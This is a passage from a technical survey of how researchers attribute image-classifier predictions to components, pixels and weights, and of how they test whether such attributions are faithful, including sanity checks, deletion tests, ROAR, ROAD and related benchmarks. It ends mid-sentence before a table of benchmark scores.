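Shah and colleagues tested the scores on random sets of components that the regression had not used. For ResNet-50 with 5% of its filters ablated, the correlation between predicted and actual margins averaged 0.65 across images. Leave-one-out reached 0.34, the best of the four older measures they tried, which did not include Neuron Shapley. On CIFAR-10, COAR's correlation was 0.74 with 10% of the filters ablated and 0.68 with 15%. Conductance and internal influence did poorly on all three networks.

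COAR was still ahead of leave-one-out with 20,000 runs, fewer than the 22,720 that leave-one-out needs for ResNet-50 (one per filter), so computing time alone doesn't explain its lead. COAR does have the advantage of learning from the same kind of ablation used in the test. Ablating 5% of ResNet-50 removes 1,136 filters at once, while leave-one-out only measures the effect of removing one at a time.

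With a correlation of 0.65, the scores explain only about 42% (0.65²) of the variation in the margin across random ablations, compared with about 12% for leave-one-out. Correlation also ignores scale, so predicted changes that were all twice the true size could still have a correlation of 1.

Some of the gap must come from interactions between filters. In the two-filter example, the best linear fit has a correlation of only 0.82, even though the data contain no noise. Shah and colleagues suggest trying non-linear predictors, such as decision trees. Estimation error probably adds to the gap, because there were only 100,000 runs to estimate 22,721 unknowns, fewer than five for each. A few filters with large effects may also produce much of the correlation, which would make it weak evidence for the other filters' scores.

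### Editing a network with the scores

If the scores are right, they should tell us which components to ablate to get a desired change. Shah and colleagues' editing method, COAR-Edit, computes attributions for a few target images, whose outputs should change, and a few reference images, whose outputs should not. It then ranks the components by a t-statistic,

$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i^T - \mu_i^R}{\sqrt{(\sigma_i^T)^2/n_T + (\sigma_i^R)^2/n_R}}$$

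where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of $w_i$ over the $n_T$ target or $n_R$ reference images. Ablating the components with the lowest $\tau_i$ should raise the margin on the target images, and ablating those with the highest should lower it. No training is involved.

One edit made ResNet-50 forget the class "chain-link fence", using 10 pictures of fences and 50 others. Two edits concerned spurious features. In Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, most training pictures of waterbirds have water behind them, so networks do badly on waterbirds over land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, networks that predict blond hair do badly on blond men. For a fourth edit, Shah and colleagues added a blue square to half of the airplane pictures in CIFAR-10, and the trained network then mistook other things with a blue square for airplanes. The last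 edit changed CLIP, a model that matches images with text, which can classify a household object as a taxi if someone sticks the word "taxi" on it.

| Accuracy measured | Components ablated | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% | 20% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 210 of 22,720 | 64% | 83% |
| CelebA, worst group | 26 of 22,720 | 47% | 85% |
| Images with the blue square | 25 of about 2,300 | 37% | 84% |
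| Images with added text (CLIP) | 300 of 82,944 | 51% | 89% |

The side effects were small, except that overall accuracy on CelebA fell by 5%. The fence edit also worked on sketches. The CLIP edit, chosen using computer-generated text, raised accuracy on photographs with real labels to 86%.

COAR-Edit could also correct individual errors. Ablating three filters changed one prediction from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". Shah and colleagues report that they could correct every ImageNet validation error separately, with a median drop in accuracy of at most 0.2%. Levin and colleagues, who zeroed the filters with the largest standardised derivatives, corrected at most 12%. Part of the difference is probably that COAR's scores have a sign, so they distinguish filters that help from filters that hurt. But a 0.2% drop on the 50,000 validation images is 100 images, far more than the one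 corrected.

### What a successful edit proves

Removing eight random filters would almost certainly not make ResNet-50 forget chain-link fences while sparing every other class, so the edits are good evidence that the top-ranked components have the removal effects that COAR predicts. They are weaker evidence for the attribution as a whole, because each edit uses only the extreme end of the ranking, and the remaining thousands of scores could be mostly noise. Shah and colleagues also do not compare their edits with leave-one-out edits, which might find some of the same filters with less computation.

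Ablation results alone do not show that the network stores the class in the ablated filters. Habbati and colleagues' networks stopped predicting a forgotten class, but its images were still easy to recognise from the late-layer activations. Shah and colleagues judged the fence edit by the network's predictions, so it too might have broken only the last steps towards the answer. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that locating a fact inside a language model does not necessarily help with editing it. Shah and colleagues see their results as support for the view that localisation does help. Both could be right, because an edit can succeed at one of several points along a computation.

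Shah and colleagues themselves warn that ablation is not removal. Zeroing a filter gives the later layers activations unlike any they had in training, much as a grey square gives a classifier an unusual image. Suppose a filter's activation $h$ is 5 on every image, and the score is

$$\max(0,\; h + g - 5)$$

where $g$ is the activation of a filter that actually responds to dogs. With $g = 1$, the score is 1. Zeroing $h$ reduces it to 0, so leave-one-out gives the constant filter a score of 1, even though the filter carries no information about the image. Conductance gives it 0, because its activation never changes as the photograph fades in. Replacing $h$ with its average over many images would also leave the score at 1.

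COAR can use other kinds of ablation, and Shah and colleagues tried halving activations instead of zeroing weights. On CIFAR-10 the scores were similar, and the correlation stayed above 0.75 for most ablation fractions between 1% and 40%. This makes it less likely that the results depend on the severity of zeroing, but unusual activations could still be a problem. In the example, halving $h$ also reduces the score to 0, because it moves the activation in the same direction as zeroing does. Replacing activations with averages, or with activations from other images, would be a more independent check.

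Whether this is an error depends on the question. An engineer who plans to delete filters wants to know what deletion does, including any damage from unusual activations, but someone who wants to know which filters recognise dogs should not credit the constant filter.

### The same methods for pixels, training images and components

The two-filter example is the two-ear classifier again, with filters in place of pixels. Zhang and colleagues argue from such parallels that researchers should study the attribution of features, training examples and components together. Their classification of methods includes these:

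| Technique | Features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove and compare | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Causal tracing |
| Shapley value | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| First derivatives | Gradient times input | Gradient similarity | Attribution patching |
| Linear fit | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Causal tracing corrupts or restores activations and measures the effect on the output. Attribution patching uses gradients to approximate that effect. Datamodels predict what a network would output for an image if the network had been trained on a different subset of the data.

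In their comparison, Zhang and colleagues found second-derivative methods for features and training examples but none for components. Such methods could measure the interactions that COAR's linear fit leaves out. Zhang and colleagues also see a practical reason to combine the fields, since a heatmap might show no reliance on a sensitive feature while component attribution finds neurons that encode it.

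They acknowledge the opposing view that the fields have different purposes and have done well separately. More specifically, the fields differ in what removal means. Retraining without a photograph produces an ordinary network that was never trained on it, so the removal is real. Blacking out a patch or zeroing a filter does not achieve this, so a method that works well for training examples may have a new problem when applied to pixels or filters.

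### Components other than filters

COAR scores whatever components the user chooses, and filters may be a poor choice. Shah and colleagues looked at the images on which particular ResNet-50 filters had the highest scores. The images for some filters shared a clear theme, such as purple flowers or watch faces, while those for other filters had nothing obvious in common. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so each neuron helps represent several features.

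Parameter decomposition tries to find better units by splitting the weights themselves. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have the weights

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

On the input (1, 1), the first piece produces the whole output, (3, 3), and the second produces nothing. On (1, −1), the second piece produces the whole output and the first produces nothing. Each piece therefore handles one kind of input, whereas both rows of the original matrix are active on both, so leave-one-out on the rows would miss this structure.

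*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced one version of this idea, attribution-based parameter decomposition. As *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes it, the method uses gradients to estimate which pieces matter for an input, then trains those pieces to reproduce the network's output on their own. Stochastic parameter decomposition instead ablates the unimportant pieces by random amounts during training. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends the stochastic method to GPT-2 small, a language model.

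*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits a model's weights into simple pieces that must add up to the original weights. Only a few pieces should matter for any one input, and ablating any combination of the others should barely change the output. To enforce this last requirement, the paper's method, VPD, searches for the combinations that change the output most. This is a stricter test than COAR's, since good predictions for random ablations do not guarantee good predictions for the worst ones.

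Most of VPD's pieces were reportedly easy to interpret in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a competing method, claims that VPD's pieces are uninterpretable in larger models and work poorly for editing.

There is much less evidence from image models. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) applies a related method, L3D, to one block of MobileNetV3-small, a compact convolutional classifier. L3D looks for directions in which to change the weights, rather than splitting the weights themselves. It chooses the directions so that, for any image, a few of them can approximately rebuild the gradient of the difference between the network's output for that image and its output for another, randomly chosen one.

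With 100 directions, the rebuilt gradients had an error of 23%. About 40% of the directions were never used, and some of the others mainly affected images with certain animal faces, colours or backgrounds. Many were harder to interpret than those from a small language model, even though the language model's rebuilt gradients had a higher error, at 40%. Chrisman and colleagues call these results primarily qualitative and did little tuning. L3D's directions also describe sensitivity, because the method works with gradients, so moving the weights far enough along one to switch off a computation may have effects that the gradient did not predict.

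## Whether the maps depend on what the network has learned

Training changes a classifier's parameters and little else, so a heatmap that explains what the network has learned should change when the parameters do. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A map that explains a trained network must depend on the network's parameters.
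2. Replacing the parameters with random numbers destroys what the network has learned.
3. If the map looks the same afterwards, it was not explaining what the network had learned.

The test is attractive because it requires only two maps of the same image and a way to compare them, so nobody has to know what the correct map looks like.

### Randomising the weights

Adebayo and colleagues started with Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. In the cascading version of the test, they randomised the weights from the top layer down through 17 blocks, until no trained weights were left. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the rest intact. They also tested a small convolutional network and a fully connected one, trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothes (Fashion-MNIST).

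They compared the maps in four ways. Two were rank correlations, which measure how closely two maps agree on the order of the pixels. One used the signed scores and the other used only their magnitudes. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch. The fourth compares the directions of edges.

Plain gradient maps changed substantially when the network's parameters were randomized. Guided backpropagation, whose maps Nie and colleagues had shown to partly copy the photograph, gave nearly the same map even for a fully random network. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays, and the maps for the trained network and a random one were almost indistinguishable.

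For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between the original and new maps, with signs kept, fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but a bird's outline stayed visible through many more steps. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM passes, but that result depends on the similarity measure. Measured by SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did.

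### Shuffling the labels

For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST training images and trained networks until they gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of those images. A network can do this only by memorising the images, and its accuracy on new ones was no better than guessing. They then compared the maps from such a network with those from a network trained on the true labels. They argue that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the maps stayed the same, the maps could not be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

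| Method | After randomising the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes substantially | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes, but not much on SSIM | Becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes | Changes, but still highlights most of the digit |

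The label test is harder to interpret than the weight test. A network that has memorised a digit's false label still has to use the digit to recognise the image, because an MNIST image contains nothing else. A map that highlights most of the digit could therefore be right both for this network and for one trained on the true labels.

### Comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no classifier and no training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues found that its output looked strikingly like some heatmaps, especially those from guided backpropagation. People who expect a network to use a bird's outline could take such a heatmap as confirmation.

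Convolution explains part of the resemblance. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one small filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions. The derivative of the output with respect to a pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are on. In an area of uniform brightness they are all on or all off, so every pixel there has the same derivative, and the derivative changes only at edges.

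For example, suppose a filter with the arbitrary weights (−2, 1) covers two neighbouring pixels at a time. On the row (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1, 1, 1), it outputs −0.1 in the dark part, −1 in the bright part and 0.8 where they meet, so only the ReLU at the edge is active. The gradient map is (0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0). The network has learned nothing, but the map correctly shows how sensitive its output is to each pixel. A map is therefore not necessarily wrong because it resembles the output of an edge detector.

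### When an unchanged map can be right

The critics generally accept that a map has to depend on the network. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, agree, but they point out that for some images the map can reasonably be the same for a random network and a trained one. A random network may respond to an MNIST digit because there is nothing else in the picture, and a trained network may respond to it because it has learned to. The map would then be right to highlight the digit in both cases.

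They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should ignore something that a random one responds to. In one, they put two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained ResNet-18 to name only the object from a fixed group that included the espresso. In their examples, the gradient and guided backpropagation maps for this network highlighted only the espresso. For a random network, and for ResNet-18 before this extra training, the maps highlighted both photographs. Yona and Greenfeld got similar results with digits that had a rectangle or circle beside them. The maps highlighted whichever one, digit or shape, the network had learned to name.

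Although these are a few examples judged by eye, they refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the parameters. They don't show that it is a good method. Nie and colleagues found that its map hardly depends on the class, so it may show where a network responds without showing which class the response supports.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly concludes that failing the weight test shows only that, for some combinations of method and task, the network's built-in structure is enough to produce something that looks like an explanation. It does not show that the method is generally insensitive to weights.

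### What randomising the top layers leaves intact

The second premise holds for a fully random network, but most steps of the cascading test use networks that are only partly random. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that these networks keep much of their original behaviour. If a pixel has no effect on the output of the lower layers, it cannot affect the layers above, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful map should give it no credit in either case.

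They also prove a result about pixels that the lower layers do not ignore. Suppose that a random layer receives $n_L$ large activations and $n_S$ small ones, and that every large one is at least $K$ times every small one. If the large ones together push a neuron's output up, the probability that the small ones push it up at least as much is no more than

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

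With equal numbers of each and $K = 10$, this is about 3%. So regions that strongly activate the trained lower layers will usually also dominate the output of random upper layers. Binder and colleagues randomised VGG-16 above its twelfth layer five times. Each time, the LRP maps still showed the outlines of a fish and a golf ball, while the surface of a lake and the grass stayed mostly blank.

Skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolutional layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores before and after were still clearly correlated. The LRP map barely changed, which is appropriate because the network itself had barely changed. Vision transformers also have skip connections, so randomising one layer should often have a limited effect on them too, though this experiment used only a convolutional network.

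This is a good reason not to require a completely new map after the first few steps of the cascade, but it doesn't justify guided backpropagation's result at the last step, when no trained layers are left.

### Noise gets the best score

The conclusion also depends on how one measures whether a map has changed. SSIM multiplies a term for average brightness by

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

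where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. Binder and colleagues prove that if the covariance cannot be negative, the expected similarity is lowest when it is zero. Two maps of pure noise achieve this, so they get the best possible score on the test. The same problem affects rank correlation and the mean squared difference.

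Suppose a method's maps before and after randomisation have a correlation of 0.8. If we add independent noise to both maps, with the same variance as the maps, the correlation falls to 0.4. This makes the method look far more sensitive to the weights, although the noise only made its maps worse.

The same network and image always give the same gradient map, but its values vary so erratically between neighbouring pixels that it scores much like noise on these measures. Binder and colleagues see this as one reason gradients beat guided backpropagation on the randomisation test. Yet guided backpropagation and several LRP rules did clearly better than gradients at finding patches that lowered the predicted probability when blurred.

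### Multiplying by the input, and the choice of random weights

Integrated Gradients multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, the map for an MNIST digit keeps the digit's outline whatever the weights are. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that removing this multiplication almost halved the SSIM between the original and randomised maps for an Inception network.

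They recommend comparing the two versions, but the version without the multiplication measures average sensitivity rather than shares. With a black baseline, a correct map of shares has to keep the digit's outline. The division of credit within that outline should change, and the rank correlation with signs suggests that it does.

The method of randomisation can matter too. Adebayo and colleagues got the same results with two distributions of random weights. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used Xavier initialisation, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, and found that the network's scores became much less smooth. The average error in Integrated Gradients' predictions of score changes rose from 2.8 to more than 12 million partway through the cascade. Part of this increase could reflect larger scores. But less smooth scores also make the sum that approximates the integral less accurate,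 so the map may change partly because of numerical error. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest using more integration steps or smoother activation functions.

### Two repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two replacements for the weight test. One, the smooth version, randomises the weights from the bottom layer up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, much as SmoothGrad does. Averaging made gradient maps look considerably less sensitive to the weights and hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore seems to explain only a small part of the difference between methods.

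The efficient version compares the trained network only with a fully random one. It measures a map's complexity $\xi$ by sorting the pixel scores into bins and computing the entropy, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins. If $e$ is the original map and $\hat{e}$ the map for the random network, the result is

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

A higher score is better, because Hedström and colleagues expect a random network to produce a less informative map. Noisy maps no longer score well automatically, since they are already complex before the network is randomized. Guided backpropagation ranked above gradients and SmoothGrad on this test, the reverse of the original finding. No method was best on every network and dataset, and in some cases Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or an LRP rule ranked slightly below a map of random numbers.

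The entropy depends only on the values in the map, not on where they are. If randomising the network moved all the highlights from a dog to the sky without changing their values, the test would not detect the change. The rise in complexity may be a useful clue, but it does not measure faithfulness.

Hedström and colleagues also compared the tests' reliability by checking whether their results stayed steady under small disturbances to the images or weights and changed under large ones. Each repaired test scored better than the original in 12 of 16 comparisons. The efficient version's clearest gains were on MNIST. On ImageNet, its scores differed from the original's by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, within the variation between runs.

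### A method designed to pass

Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, multiply the gradient by the input to compute a map for every class. In the chosen class's map, they keep a pixel's positive score only if no other class gives it a higher one, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. They set all other pixels to zero. In a network with random weights and 1,000 classes, only one or two pixels in a thousand meet either condition by chance, so the map goes almost blank and the method passes the sanity check.

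The rule removes edges that appear on every class's map, but it can also remove real evidence. If a floppy ear adds 3 to the score for "beagle" and 4 to the score for "basset hound", the "beagle" map leaves out the ear, even if other evidence gives "beagle" the highest score. Passing the test does not show whether the map should leave out the ear.

Even a map that explains nothing can pass the test. A program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and fill the map with noise, so that changing any weight would change the whole map. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive method should satisfy. Binder and colleagues would use it only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

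Failing the randomisation test is stronger evidence than passing it, especially if the network is fully random and the picture contains things that the trained network should ignore. If a network that has learned nothing gives the same guided backpropagation map of a bird as Inception v3, the map cannot explain what Inception v3 learned about birds. The espresso examples show that, for other images, the same method's maps can depend on training. Someone with a single photograph can find out which case applies by also computing the map for a randomised copy of the network.

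## Deleting the highlighted pixels as a test of faithfulness

A map can depend on the network's weights and still rank the wrong pixels first. The usual way to check the ranking is to delete pixels in the map's order, most important first, and record the probability of the class after each step. The faster the probability falls, the better the map. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both this deletion test and an insertion test, which adds the pixels to a blank image in the same order. In the insertion test, a faster rise in probability indicates a better map.

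Each test reduces its curve to one number, the area under it. If $x^{-k}$ is the image without its top $k$ pixels out of $N$, the deletion score is

$$A_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{P_c(x^{-(k-1)}) + P_c(x^{-k})}{2}$$

The insertion score has the same form, with images that contain only the top $k$ pixels.

This example uses the two-ear classifier with a third pixel that it ignores. Pixels 1 and 2 are the ears. The image is (1, 1, 1), the baseline is black, and we use the score in place of the probability.

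| Order | Deletion curve | Deletion area | Insertion curve | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.83 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.50 |

A map's deletion score depends on how early it ranks all the evidence, so the second order scores worse because it leaves an ear until last. Its insertion score depends only on how early it ranks enough evidence, and one ear is enough, so the first two orders score the same. The two tests can therefore give different results for the same map without either being wrong. In this example, 0.50 is the best deletion score any map of the image could get, so a poor score may mean that an image contains a lot of redundant evidence rather than that the map is bad.

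### Lost evidence or a damaged image

The probability can fall because the deleted pixels contained evidence, or because the image no longer looks like anything the network saw in training. The second effect appeared when Jain and colleagues blacked out patches of images, which pushed ResNet-50 towards answers like "crossword puzzle".

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify them, but the original network could not use it.

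This makes low deletion scores hard to interpret. When Hooker and colleagues ran the test without retraining, gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all seemed to work because accuracy dropped steeply, but it also dropped steeply for random maps.

### Retraining after removal

Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
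2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

A larger drop in accuracy means a better map. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution methods on ImageNet, a set of food photographs, and a set of bird photographs. For both this test and a reversed version, which keeps the top pixels and removes the rest, they needed a total of 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. The reversed version was of little use because all the methods scored about the same on it.

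Gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than random maps on any of the three datasets, and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad did no better than random either, and when applied to gradients or Integrated Gradients it did worse than a single map. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean.

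The basic methods seem to have done poorly partly because of how the test handles signs. Squaring a single map, with no averaging, made it slightly better than random. Squaring can change the order of the pixels only if some scores are negative, so the original ranking must have put strong evidence against the class at the bottom. That evidence stayed in the images, where a new network could learn from it.

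Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one that produced the maps. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, it is less safe to conclude that the pixels were uninformative to the original network. Suppose every training photograph of a horse has a watermark, and a network recognises horses by the watermark alone. A faithful map ranks the watermark first. But once ROAR removes the watermark from all the photographs, the new network learns what horses look like, and its accuracy barely drops. ROAR then gives a low score to a map that correctly identified what the original network relied on.

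The artificial dataset that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR has the same problem. It has 16 features, generated by

$$x_i = \frac{a_i z}{10} + d_i\,\eta + \frac{\varepsilon_i}{10}$$

where the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive, and $a_i$ is zero for all but four features. They deleted the twelve "uninformative" features first, as the worst possible ranking would. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly. With retraining, it held until the informative features started to go, and Hooker and colleagues took this as the correct result.

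However, all 16 features share the disturbance $\eta$, which is much larger than the signal. A least-squares model generally gives weight to the twelve features because it can use them to estimate the disturbance and subtract it. The original model did use these features, so the drop in its accuracy was a correct result. The retrained model shows that the other four features are enough to predict the label, which is a fact about the data.

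ROAR also seems to favour smooth maps. Hooker and colleagues noticed that deleting the pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed whole objects, while the other methods led to deletions scattered over the image. A network can often predict a missing pixel from its neighbours, so scattered deletions destroy little information. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), a ROAR test on CIFAR-10 showed no drop in accuracy for Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were gone. The paper's own method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM at first, but matched it once its maps were smoothed. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so the improvement is hard to attribute to greater faithfulness.

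### Holes that reveal the class

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another way retraining can give a misleading result. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A perfect map highlights the object, so deletion leaves a grey hole on the same side. The new network can then classify every image correctly from the position of the hole, which makes the perfect map look worthless.

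They describe the leak using mutual information. $I(A; B)$ is the number of bits that knowing $A$ reveals about $B$. For the class $C$, the mask $M$ of deleted pixels and the altered image $x'$,

$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x')$$

The left-hand side largely determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. In the left-or-right example, this term is 0 because nothing useful remains. The second term is 1 bit because the mask reveals the class. The third term is 0 because the hole is visible in the image, so being told the mask adds nothing. The total is 1 bit, all of it from the hole. If the filling hid the hole completely, the third term would be 1 bit and cancel the second, giving the correct total of 0.

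In practice, the masks leak a lot of information about the class. Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on only the black-and-white masks from CIFAR-10 images. With one attribution method's masks, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the holes harder to spot. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

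$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If some neighbours are missing too, their equations are linked, so the software solves them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot recognise a filled pixel as an exact average.

To see whether this helped, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods in two ways, by deleting the most important pixels first and by deleting the least important first. Their table of rank correlations can be summarised as follows:

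| Rankings compared | Single fill colour | Neighbour averages |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

With a single fill colour, a method's rank in one version of the test did not predict its rank in the other. Averaging Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad was the best of four variants when the test removed the least important pixels first, and the worst when it removed the most important first. With the new filling, it was the best in both. Retraining then hardly changed the ranking, so ROAD skips it, which cuts the time to evaluate one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

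Rong and colleagues suggest that the leak caused much of the disagreement. That is plausible for the retrained networks, but a network that never trained on images with holes could not have learned to use the leak. Without retraining, the improvement probably comes from the images looking more natural.

Agreement between the two orders is also only indirect evidence that a test is right, because both versions can share a bias. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that both ROAR and ROAD favour blurry maps. This is to be expected of ROAD, which fills in each deleted pixel by averaging its neighbours. Adjacent pixels in CIFAR-10 images have a correlation of 0.89, so the average restores an isolated pixel almost perfectly. A map with scattered highlights therefore deletes very little information, and only a map with large, solid highlights removes anything that the filling cannot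 restore.

### Testing the replacement

A 2026 proposal changes what "deleted" means. Adversarial Information Masking, by Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, first makes an adversarial copy of the image, in which every pixel has moved by a small amount chosen to increase the network's error. To delete a pixel, it takes the value from that copy:

$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot x^{\text{adv}}$$

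Replacing deleted pixels with adversarial values leaves no grey holes and needs no retraining. Hsieh and colleagues compared these values with zeros and with a version of ROAD's interpolation on images, sound and brain recordings. For images, Grad-CAM ranked first with zeros and with interpolation, but SmoothGrad-CAM++, a smoothed relative, ranked first with adversarial values.

To decide which replacement to trust, they repeated the test with random maps. A random map contains no information, so deleting its top pixels should do as much harm as deleting its bottom ones, and they treat any gap between the two curves as a sign that the replacement is biased. Adversarial values generally gave the smallest gap. But the top and bottom tenths of a random map are both random samples of the pixels, so the two curves must agree on average for any replacement, however badly it damages the image. Any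 gap is due to chance, so it measures how noisy the replacement makes the scores and is little evidence of bias.

They also checked whether the methods' ranking stayed the same when they deleted the least important pixels first. Adversarial values gave the most consistent ranking in 30 of 48 configurations, but in only 5 of the 9 for images. Interpolation did better in the other 4. Hsieh and colleagues caution that a consistent ranking can still be biased, for example when interpolation leaves evidence behind.

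The adversarial version measures something closer to sensitivity than to the effect of removal. If the copy may change each pixel by at most 0.1, the two ears go from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.9) at worst, and the score stays at 1. By this test, neither ear would matter, so a correct map of shares could fail it.

### How far the rankings agree

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran the deletion test on a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They deleted patches in four ways. Two used extreme values, far darker or brighter than anything in the scans, and one used the darkest value in each scan. The last, attention masking, stops the transformer from attending to the patch at all. Some of their deletion scores, where lower is better, were:

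| Map | Extreme black | Darkest value in scan | Extreme white | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

When deleted patches are filled with extreme black, HiResCAM appears slightly worse than random, and all three methods score close to the random maps. With attention masking, all three are clearly better than random. The random maps' score also rises from 0.355 with black patches to 0.512 with masking, which suggests that the black patches themselves caused much of the earlier fall in confidence by disrupting the model. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which weights attention by the gradients for a class, score higher than HiResCAM in both tests, though their order varies and their confidence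 intervals overlap.

The comparison also depends on whether a map explains a single class. Plain attention maps are the same for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes to make the comparison fair. Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which is worse than attention rollout's 0.413. The researchers conclude that part of the advantage of class-specific methods comes from information about the class. But the averaged maps also used absolute gradients, so two things changed at once. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and it is unclear whether the ranking would hold for a more accurate one.

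*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, from 2026, compares 11 methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images. These are some of its average scores for 5,000 ImageNet photographs:
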